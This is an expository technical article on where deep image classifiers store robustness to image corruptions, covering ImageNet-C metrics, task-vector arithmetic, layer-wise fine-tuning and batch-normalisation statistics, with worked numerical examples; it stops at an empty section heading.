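# Where deep networks store robustness to image corruptions, and whether it can be added and combined

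## Image corruptions, robust training and weight space

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog". Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, and a network trained on clean photographs usually does well on other clean photographs but much worse on noisy, blurred or foggy ones. A *corruption* is a degradation like these that changes the pixels but not the correct label. *Corruption robustness* is the ability to keep returning the correct label when an image is corrupted. Engineers usually obtain it by training on degraded images. Training changes the network's weights, the millions of stored numbers that determine what it computes, so any robustness gained must lie in the difference between the old and new weights.

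Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, proposed that networks store robustness linearly. On their account, subtracting one network's weights from another's gives a difference that confers robustness and can be scaled up or down, added to other such differences and transferred to other networks.

Their measurements give an idea of how much accuracy there is to gain. They tested VGG-16, a 16-layer network design from 2014, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. After training on clean images, the network labelled 92.59% of clean test images correctly, but only 65.44% when the same images were strongly corrupted. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, accuracy fell from 61.28% to 23.58%.

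### Measuring robustness to corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the test images of CIFAR-10. The 15 types fall into four families, and each family has one extra type, beyond the 15, meant for tuning a method before the real test.

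| Family | Standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most corruption types imitate something that happens to real cameras. Shot noise comes from light arriving in discrete particles, impulse noise from flipped bits, and frost from ice on the lens. Many later papers, including Cai and colleagues', pool all 19 types.

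Each type comes at five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to ruin the image, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image in the standard set. Papers use different severities, so a robust accuracy of 65% in one may not be comparable to 65% in another. Hendrycks and Dietterich average over all five, while Cai and colleagues use severity 5 by default. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

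These tests measure average behaviour. If $C$ is the set of corruptions, $f$ the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its label, corruption robustness is the expected accuracy

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is a separate and much larger field. It concerns the worst case, in which an attacker picks the small change to the pixels that most harms a particular classifier, whereas corruptions such as fog are not chosen to harm it.

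Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

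and the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c^f$ over the 15 standard types, written as a percentage. Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog, from severity 1 to 5, were 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and a newer network's were 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85%. The sums are 395 and 280, and the newer network's corruption error for fog is 71%. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a network can do worse than that: SqueezeNet, a small design, scored 104.4.

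The widely used ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 in 2019, which is thus not an error rate of 76.7%. A network can also lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on all images, corrupted or not. To measure the effect of corruption separately, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing, which gives a *relative* mCE. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on that measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Although it classified images better than AlexNet, corruption increased its error by at least as much.

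mCE values from different papers should be compared with care. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained their own ResNet-50 with the same clean error as the earlier one, 23.9%, but measured an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7, so a gap of four points between two papers may not be meaningful. Papers also differ in how they compute mCE. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take in both images and text, keeps the formula but averages over 49 corruption types and normalizes by its own reference model.

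### Robustness through training, and its price

Training a network on foggy images makes it better at handling fog, but may not help it with other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich review early experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not protect against other blurs, and training on several blurs slightly lowered performance. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, confirm that training on particular corruptions can lower accuracy on clean images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still lists the failure to generalise to unseen corruptions as an established result.

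The benchmark forbids training on its corruptions because a network trained on all 15 types will score well without having become robust in any general sense. Cai and colleagues break this rule on purpose. They want to find where a network stores its robustness to fog, so they need networks that are sure to have it. Their robust accuracies therefore shouldn't be ranked against scores from methods that followed the rule.

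AugMix shows how one can obey it. The method shows the network a great variety of mildly distorted images, none of them distorted in the ways that the benchmark tests. For each training image it does the following:

1. It builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. Operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast or brightness, are off the menu.
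2. It blends the three resulting images with random weights, then blends the result with the original image. The blending keeps the picture recognisable, where a long chain of operations would wreck it.
3. It makes two such mixtures and adds a penalty to the training objective when the network's predictions for the original and the two mixtures disagree.

On ImageNet-C this lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. On CIFAR-10-C, with a different network, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random operation chains alone brought the error down to 17.0%, and blending and the penalty accounted for the rest of the drop.

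With AugMix, clean error on ImageNet fell from 23.9% to 22.4% in this experiment, although part of the gain probably came from training for 180 epochs (passes over the data), twice the usual number for this recipe. Other methods reduced clean accuracy. For example, training on images repainted in the style of artworks lowered the mCE to 73.3 but raised clean error to 27.2%.

The price is plainest when the training images carry the test corruptions themselves. Cai and colleagues trained networks on all 19 types at once and compared them with standard models, meaning networks of the same architecture trained on clean images only:

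| Images and network | Clean accuracy, standard → augmented (%) | Robust accuracy, standard → augmented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.59 → 89.58 | 65.44 → 84.34 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.44 → 67.34 | 36.76 → 56.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 61.28 → 52.11 | 23.58 → 43.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 65.72 → 59.17 | 29.65 → 47.96 |

Robust accuracy rises by 18 to 20 points in all four rows of the table, while the loss in clean accuracy ranges from 3 points on the easiest images to 9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Cai and colleagues suggest informally that a network with more conditions to cover fits clean images less closely. The table is consistent with this, since a harder task leaves less spare capacity, but four rows can't establish it. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) suspect more specifically that features that stay stable under corruption may crowd out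 features that are fragile but useful on clean images.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to train a separate network for each corruption. Nineteen specialists averaged 88.97% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, better than the single augmented network, and the standard model was still available for clean images. But this takes twenty times the storage and requires an *oracle*, something that identifies which corruption is present. Weight differences are attractive in practice because they could reduce the storage. If a specialist differs from the standard model in only a few weights, one could store the standard model once and keep a small difference file for each corruption.

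### Where current models stand

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with about seven billion weights, trained on images without human labels, and reports an mCE of 19.6, which is very roughly a fifth of AlexNet's errors. The next best models in the same comparison were PEcore at 22.7 and the earlier DINOv2 at 24.1. In each case the researchers froze the large model and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, using clean ImageNet images.

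Networks of more ordinary size, trained on ImageNet itself, remain far behind. Yang and colleagues report 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional design. Their own method lowered ConvNeXt-Base's figure to 50.7, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.9%, so the trade-off persists in 2026.

The scores of the very large models are harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and JPEG artefacts are common in large web image collections, so the training data of models built on them already includes the test corruptions. They searched one of these collections, LAION, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C images. They also compared the statistics of image features and found LAION closer to ImageNet-C (a distance of about 40) than to a new set of deliberately artificial distortions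 (about 70). A model that learned to handle fog from many foggy training images is still robust to fog. But web-trained models remain vulnerable to some corruptions. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, by 9.4%.

Older and smaller networks, though, are better for studying where robustness is stored, because one can train a VGG-16 with and without fog and compare the two. A model trained on everything from the start has no counterpart trained without fog to subtract from it.

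### Weights as points in a space

A deep network processes an image in *layers*, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50, most layers consist of small filters that slide across the image. A filter might respond to vertical edges, for example, and output a map of where they appear. Each such map is called a *channel*. The first layers, also called shallow layers, detect fine local patterns, and deeper layers combine these into parts and objects. Noise and blur change fine local patterns, so the first layers are a plausible cause when a network fails on noisy or blurred images.

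The filters' entries are weights. The CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 takes up 58.8 megabytes, or about 14.7 million weights at four bytes each. These weights are the coordinates of a single point that represents the network in *weight space*, which has one dimension for each weight. Training moves this point. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further on new data, and it usually moves the point a short way.

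Once networks are points, one can do geometry with them. *Interpolation* between networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ means walking along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B = \theta_A + \alpha(\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A *task vector*, a term that Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the displacement that fine-tuning produced:

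$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{init}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ holds the weights before fine-tuning. Adding $\alpha\tau$ to a network's weights, with no further training, is *patching*.

A network with two weights shows the arithmetic. Let the starting point be $\theta_{\text{init}} = (1.0,\ 2.0)$. Fine-tuning on noisy images leads to $(1.4,\ 1.9)$ and fine-tuning on foggy images, again from the start, leads to $(0.9,\ 2.6)$. The task vectors are

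$$\tau_{\text{noise}} = (0.4,\ -0.1), \qquad \tau_{\text{fog}} = (-0.1,\ 0.6).$$

Adding half of the noise vector gives $(1.2,\ 1.95)$, the midpoint between the starting model and the noise model. Adding both vectors in full gives $(1.3,\ 2.5)$.

These sums can always be computed, but the resulting network may not behave sensibly, because its output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose the two weights sit in successive layers, so that the network multiplies its input by both. For an input of 1, the starting network returns $1.0 \times 2.0 = 2.00$, the noise model 2.66 and the fog model 2.34. Adding half the noise vector to the starting weights gives 2.34, close to the midpoint of 2.33 between 2.00 and 2.66. Adding both full vectors gives $1.3 \times 2.5 = 3.25$, whereas adding the separate output changes of 0.66 and 0.34 would give only 3.00. The extra 0.25 arises because each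 vector's change to one weight is multiplied by the other vector's change to the other weight. A real network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so even this approximate agreement is not guaranteed.

Another reason to think that a change in weights could stand in for a corruption, or cancel it, is that the two are interchangeable for a single artificial neuron, as Trinh and colleagues point out. A neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds the products. If a corruption adds $\epsilon$ to the inputs, the effect is the same as multiplying each weight by $1 + \epsilon/x$ and leaving the inputs clean, provided that no input is zero. For example, if $w = (2, 1)$, $x = (1, 4)$ and $\epsilon = (0.5, -1)$, the corrupted inputs give $2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 3 = 6$. The altered weights are $(3,\ 0.75)$, which also give $3 + 3 = 6$ on the clean inputs. But the factor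 $1 + \epsilon/x$ depends on the image, while a stored weight difference has to work for every foggy image at once, and the identity doesn't guarantee that such a difference exists.

### Three claims in one

"Networks store robustness linearly" is really three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

The claim about location is that robustness to corruptions is stored in particular layers, probably the first ones. Researchers can test this by changing only those layers and measuring how much of the robustness appears. Even if the claim is true, adding together the weight changes for different corruptions may not work. For example, fog and noise might require changing the same first-layer filter in opposite directions, which would make the sum of the two changes useless.

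The claim about *arithmetic* is that weight differences can be scaled and added. A smaller dose should give a milder version of the same robustness, and two differences together should protect against both corruptions. As the two-weight network shows, success at scaling is no evidence of success at adding. Nor does "linear" mean that accuracy climbs in proportion to the dose. It can't, since accuracy stops at 100%. The claim is that the operations on the weights are linear ones and that the networks they produce still work. It doesn't need the location claim either, because a difference spread thinly over all layers could scale and add just as well. (Cai and colleagues don't use the plain task vector here but a trimmed version of it, the robust weight signature, from which they have removed the part that clean training would have produced anyway.)

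The *transfer* claim is that a weight difference taken from one model works in another, for instance that robustness extracted from a CIFAR-10 network helps a network trained on ImageNet. The architectures must match for the subtraction and addition to make sense, but that is not enough. Swapping two filters in a layer, along with the weights applied to their outputs, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. A difference meant for the filter in position 7 would then be added to the filter that replaced it. Two networks with a shared starting point are more likely to keep their filters in corresponding positions, so a successful transfer between them is little evidence that transfer works between networks that began training from different random weights.

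## Why changing the first layers can undo a corruption

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, ran experiments relevant to the claim about location, using image corruptions and several other differences between training and test data. Their method, *surgical fine-tuning*, retrains a few neighbouring layers on a small set of new examples and freezes all the others, so that those keep their old weights. Engineers usually freeze the early layers and retrain the last few, but on corrupted images Lee and colleagues got the best results by retraining the early layers and freezing the rest.

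### Cancelling a blur with two pixels

They explain the result with a network of two layers,

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and each row of the matrix $B$ holds the first-layer weights of one hidden unit. The function $\phi$, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The vector $v$ holds the last-layer weights, which combine the hidden units into one output. Suppose that a corruption multiplies every image by the same matrix $A$, so that the network receives $Ax$ instead of $x$. If $A$ has an inverse, one can replace $B$ with $BA^{-1}$:

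$$v^\top \phi\big(BA^{-1}\,Ax\big) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

The repaired network gives each corrupted image exactly the output that the old network gave the clean version. One weight change works for all images because the corruption alters every image in the same way, whereas the single-neuron identity of Trinh and colleagues required a different change for each image.

Take an image of two pixels and a blur that mixes a quarter of each pixel into the other:

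$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the network has a single hidden unit with weights $B = (1, -2)$, and $v = 1$. The clean image $(1.0,\ 0.2)$ gives $1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The blur turns the image into $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, and the output drops to $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. The repaired weights $BA^{-1} = (2.5,\ -3.5)$ give $2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6$ on the blurred image, the same output as for the clean one.

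Changing only $v$ can't achieve this, because the hidden unit outputs zero for the blurred image and any multiple of zero is zero. A second image, $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, has a clean output of 0.7 and a blurred output of 0.1. Setting $v = 7$ would correct the second image but leave the first at zero. Lee and colleagues prove the general point with a more drastic case, $A = -I$, which flips the sign of every pixel value. If all hidden units are positive on clean images, they are all zero on the flipped ones, so the last layer receives no information about the image.

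### Corruptions that no first layer can undo

Lee and colleagues count Gaussian blur and changes of brightness among the corruptions that fit their model, but the fit is only approximate. Adding a constant to every pixel is not a matrix multiplication, although a real network can cancel it with the constant term that its first layer usually has. If the brighter pixels hit the maximum value, the differences between them are lost. In a convolutional network, $B$ is also restricted because each filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels. Exactly reversing a blur generally takes a much wider filter, so it would require several early layers.

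Pixelation replaces each small square of pixels with its average. This is still multiplication by a matrix, as Lee and colleagues point out, but the matrix has no inverse. For example, the two-pixel images $(1.0,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.2,\ 1.0)$ both become $(0.6,\ 0.6)$. The network above should return 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second, but it now receives the same input for both, so no choice of weights in any layer can make it return both answers.

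The repair becomes steadily more fragile as the blur approaches full averaging. If the blur mixes a share $m$ of each pixel into the other, it multiplies the difference between the two pixels by $1 - 2m$, and the repair has to divide by that factor to restore it. The repair therefore doubles the difference at $m = 0.25$ and multiplies it by ten at $m = 0.45$, along with any rounding error or camera noise in the blurred picture.

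Random noise also breaks the model, because it adds a different pattern $\epsilon$ to each image, which no fixed $A$ can describe. A first layer can become less sensitive to noise, for example by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but it can't subtract a pattern that changes from image to image. The benchmark's fog and frost also vary between images. So the algebra covers only part of the benchmark, and if tuning the first layer helps with noise, it must do so by some means other than $BA^{-1}$.

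### Why tuning fewer weights can work better

The algebra also doesn't explain why freezing the later layers should *help*. Full fine-tuning can change $B$ as well, so it could find the same repair. Lee and colleagues explain the benefit with a theorem about small samples.

The theorem omits the ReLU, so the network is linear. Clean images lie along only some of the directions in pixel space. The new data are half clean images and half images along directions where clean images never lie, and the rule linking images to answers is the same for both. Training then uses a small sample of this mixture.

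As an example, suppose a network has one hidden unit and each image has three coordinates, one per direction. The correct answer is the sum of the coordinates, and the third coordinate is zero in clean images. After training on clean images, the network has $v = 1$ and first-layer weights $b = (1, 1, 0)$. The new sample contains one image along direction 1 and one along direction 3, but none along direction 2.

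With $v$ frozen, training moves $b$ to $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct everywhere. When both layers are trained, $v$ changes too. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps $v^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$ constant, here at $-1$, and $b_2$ stays at 1 because no image in the sample has a component along direction 2. Training stops when the outputs $v b_1$ and $v b_3$ both equal 1. Together these conditions give $v^4 = 2$, or $v \approx 1.19$. The network now fits both images in the sample, but along direction 2 it returns 1.19 instead of the correct value of 1, which it returned before fine-tuning.

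In general, let the new images add $d_{\text{orth}}$ directions to the $d_{\text{src}}$ directions of clean images, and let $n$ be the size of the sample. If

$$10\, d_{\text{orth}} \log\frac{2}{\delta} \;<\; n \;<\; d_{\text{src}},$$

and the network has one hidden unit, first-layer tuning ends with zero error on the whole mixture with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Full fine-tuning has a positive error at every moment of training. For one new direction and $\delta = 0.05$, the left side comes to about 37 examples.

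This proves only that full tuning *can* lose, not that it will lose on ImageNet. Half of the theorem's new data are also clean images, whereas a real corruption alters every image. I think the explanation of forgetting is the part most likely to carry over. When the last layer changes to fit a few examples, the output also changes for inputs those examples don't cover.

### The fine-tuning experiments

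For CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-26, a convolutional network with three blocks of layers and a separate last layer. For each of 14 corruptions at severity 5, they fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled corrupted images and tested on other images with the same corruption. They fine-tuned each block alone and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network. For ImageNet-C, they used a ResNet-50, 15 corruptions and 5,000 images (five per class).

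The same comparison covered two other kinds of change. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but their contents differ, as when "vegetables" covers different vegetables in the old and new data. In a label-level shift, the images look the same but their relation to the labels changes. For example, CIFAR-Flip renumbers the ten classes in reverse order. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading cue such as the background predicts the label in the old data but not in the new.

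| New data | Kind of change | Best part to tune | No tuning (%) | All layers (%) | Best part alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruption | first block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | corruption | first block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | feature-level | middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | feature-level | middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | label-level | last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
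| Waterbirds | label-level | last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | label-level | last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

When the change is closer to the output, the best layers to tune are too. This is good evidence that early layers are not simply the best ones to tune for every task. It also agrees with a second result from the two-layer model. If the correct answers are all multiplied by $t$, replacing $v$ with $tv$ repairs the network exactly, but changing $B$ can fail. For example, when $t = -1$ and all the last-layer weights are positive, no first layer can produce a negative output.

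For corruptions, most of the gain comes from fine-tuning at all, rather than from limiting it to the first layers. Full fine-tuning adds 27 points on CIFAR-10-C, and tuning only the first block adds another 3. On ImageNet-C, that restriction adds less than one point. Tuning only the first block still beat full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10-C with as few as one image per class, but the gap narrowed as the number of images grew.

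Lee and colleagues also tried learning without labels. They used MEMO, an earlier method that makes altered copies of a test image and adjusts the weights so that the average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. Over ten corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, accuracy without adjustment was 67.8%. When they reset the weights after every image, adjusting all layers gave 71.7% and adjusting only the first layer gave 69.0%. When they let the changes accumulate across images, adjusting only the first layer gave 75.4% and adjusting all layers gave 69.7%. Adjusting only the first layer was therefore better only when errors could build up, which fits the account of forgetting.

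The results for single corruptions fit the algebra less well. With accumulating changes to the first layer, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 51.6% to 68.1%, the largest gain among the ten corruptions. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.2% under defocus blur, which is much closer to a fixed invertible matrix, and by less than a point under brightness changes. Accuracy under noise had more room to improve, but $BA^{-1}$ can't describe noise, so the first layer must be doing something besides inverting a matrix to produce the largest gain there.

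In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the images clean but added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then tuned each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
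| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

When one of the three blocks was damaged, tuning that block worked best, and tuning a different one often left accuracy below 50%. But when the last layer was damaged, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the last layer.

### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector in an *embedding layer*, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. The embedding layer is the closest counterpart to the first layer of a convolutional network, but tuning it alone has done little to improve robustness to corruptions.

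Lee and colleagues tested MEMO on ImageNet-C with a small transformer. When changes were allowed to accumulate, accuracy was 46.5% without tuning, 46.4% after tuning one layer inside the first block, 49.0% after tuning the whole first block, and 1.8% after tuning the whole network. *Mint* (2025), a method for adapting CLIP-style models to corrupted test images, includes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C. Updating the patch-embedding layer gave 63.6%, the last block 63.4%, and the normalisation layers throughout the image encoder 71.0%.

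Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture in *ZOTTA*. They adapted a transformer to ImageNet-C without labels, changing only the scale and shift parameters of three consecutive normalisation layers at a time. Adapting layers 3 to 5 worked better than adapting all layers, and adapting layers 6 to 8 worked worse. Changing the first layer, layer 0, noticeably lowered accuracy. They also ran 64 clean and 64 shifted images through the network and clustered the features at each layer into two groups. In shallow layers the groups largely matched the split between clean and shifted images, but in deep layers the match was close to chance.

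That result supports changing early layers, but not specifically the first ones. The comparison with tuning all layers needs some caution, because ZOTTA estimates gradients by trial perturbations, and the estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. Tuning fewer layers therefore has an advantage under this method, whichever layers are chosen.

The training algorithm matters too. Lee and colleagues tuned a CLIP transformer on tissue images from a new hospital, where differences in lighting make the change resemble a corruption. With plain gradient descent (SGD), tuning only the embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy and tuning everything gave 92.3%. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, the results were 96.9% and 96.4%. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) instead proposes freezing the embedding layer and training the rest. But its models were not trained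 on any of the shifted data, so the embedding layer had no particular shift to undo.

In other work, effects of a shift appear late in the network. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned all layers of a transformer on blurred images, which raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. When they applied the final classifier to each layer's output, the tuned network gave the correct class a higher probability than the original did only from the middle-to-late layers on. The decisive weights could still be in earlier layers, because a change there may affect the classifier's output only after later layers have processed it.

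*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on intermediate layers often do better on shifted data than those trained on the features just before the output. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds the same pattern in transformers, where the final layers do worse as the shift gets stronger. So unrepaired early layers can still pass on useful information. But both papers cover distribution shifts in general, and corruptions may behave differently.

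### From the best place to repair to the place of storage

Even if the first block is the best place to repair a standard model, a robust model may store its robustness elsewhere. If the hidden unit in the two-pixel network has weights $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, -2)$, the blur halves the output. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$, which is $(2, -2)$, restores the output exactly, and so does doubling $v$ and leaving $B$ alone. The repair can be made in either layer, and which one does better in an experiment may depend on how training proceeds.

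The shrinking advantage of tuning only the first block supports the same conclusion. Part of that advantage comes from limiting how far a small sample can move the weights, and other ways of limiting the weights can provide some of the same benefit. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues let all layers change but penalised the changes. This gave 81.7% accuracy, more than half of the way from full tuning to tuning the first block alone. On ImageNet-C, the same penalty gave 48.8%, worse than full tuning, so it can't replace choosing the right layers. With plentiful data, full tuning may be just as accurate as tuning the first block, but its accuracy doesn't show which layers it changed.

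The best layers to change can also depend on the training objective, which should not happen if they reveal where robustness is stored. In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) adapted a ResNet-18 to new visual domains without labels, one block at a time. The best block depended on the domain, as in Lee and colleagues' work, but for the same domain it also depended on which of two objectives they used. These were not corruption tests, but the network and the shift were the same for both objectives, so the difference must come from the repair procedure.

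Gradients don't reliably identify the right layers either. Lee and colleagues gave larger learning rates to layers with large gradients relative to their weights and reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 82.8% from tuning the first block. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tried to correct a ResNet-18's mistakes on clean images by retraining three of its seven groups of layers. The choice based on gradients ranked 11th of the 35 possible, no better than a random pick.

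The best place to change a behaviour is not necessarily the place that holds it. The clearest evidence comes from language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a standard method to locate 652 facts in the layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They then edited one layer at a time to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. These results are about facts rather than image corruptions, but they are a reason not to assume that robustness is stored in the layers where changes best restore it.

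A more direct approach is to measure where the weights move during fine-tuning. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) does this for five robot-control models that take in images and instructions, fine-tuning one region at a time. The vision encoder's weights moved most when visual appearance changed, and the language component's weights moved most when the instructions changed. The paper treats the size of the movement as a proxy for how much a region needs to adapt, but notes that it does not measure whether the region is causally necessary.

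## How much robustness normalisation statistics account for

Besides weights, many convolutional networks store a mean and a variance for each channel, which their *batch normalisation* layers use to rescale the channel's values. Replacing these statistics with ones measured on corrupted images removes a large share of the errors on such images without any training. An experiment can therefore show that robustness comes from the weights only if it rules out the statistics as the source of the gain.

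### What the stored numbers do

A batch normalisation layer usually follows a convolutional layer. To each value $x$ in a channel (an *activation*) it applies

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are trained weights. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them. After training, it uses those averages for every image, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

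Suppose a channel responds to edges, and its activations on four clean images are 1, 1, 3 and 3. The stored mean is 2 and the stored variance is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\epsilon$ ignored, the layer outputs −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 1 and 1. Fog weakens the edges and shrinks the activations to 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2. Normalising these with the stored statistics gives −1.6, −1.6, −0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU sets them all to zero. The channel's activations still differ between the two pairs of images, but the ReLU removes the difference before it reaches later layers. On the foggy images, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Normalising with these instead gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as on the clean images.

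The same method cancels any corruption that multiplies a channel by a positive constant and adds another constant, but it can't remove noise. If the clean channel has a variance of 1 and noise adds 3, the total variance is 4 and the layer divides by 2. The mean and variance are then correct, but the gap between the two pairs of images has halved and most of the remaining variation is noise.

Whether this repair counts as a change of weights is partly a matter of convention, because changing the weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can have the same effect as changing the statistics. In the fog example, the new statistics change $y = x - 2$ to $y = 2.5x - 2$. Keeping the old statistics and setting $\gamma = 2.5$ and $\beta = 3$ gives the same function.

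### Re-estimating the statistics without training

*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) includes this repair as a baseline, measuring new statistics on each batch of test images. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the repair cut a WideResNet-28's error from 43.5% to 20.4%. On ImageNet-C at the same severity, it cut a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 68.6%, a smaller proportional reduction.

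Two groups had reported the effect in June 2020. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so the new statistics recovered 11.5 of the roughly 37 points lost to corruption, just under a third. All 25 pre-trained networks they tested improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an mCE of 60.28 with a ResNet-50 and batches of 100 images, though they averaged over 19 corruption types instead of 15.

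Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features a network relies on are often still present in the corrupted image. Rescaling could not recover features that fog had destroyed.

Nado and colleagues also measured the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which worked almost as well. So one can store a corruption's statistics, which are only two numbers per channel, and switch them in when needed, as one could with a weight difference.

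Whether the correction works depends on which layers are updated. When Nado and colleagues updated only the last normalisation layer, the network did worse than with no update. Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts in a ResNet-50's early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the feature maps. Neither result suggests that the mismatch is confined to the first few layers.

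### What training adds

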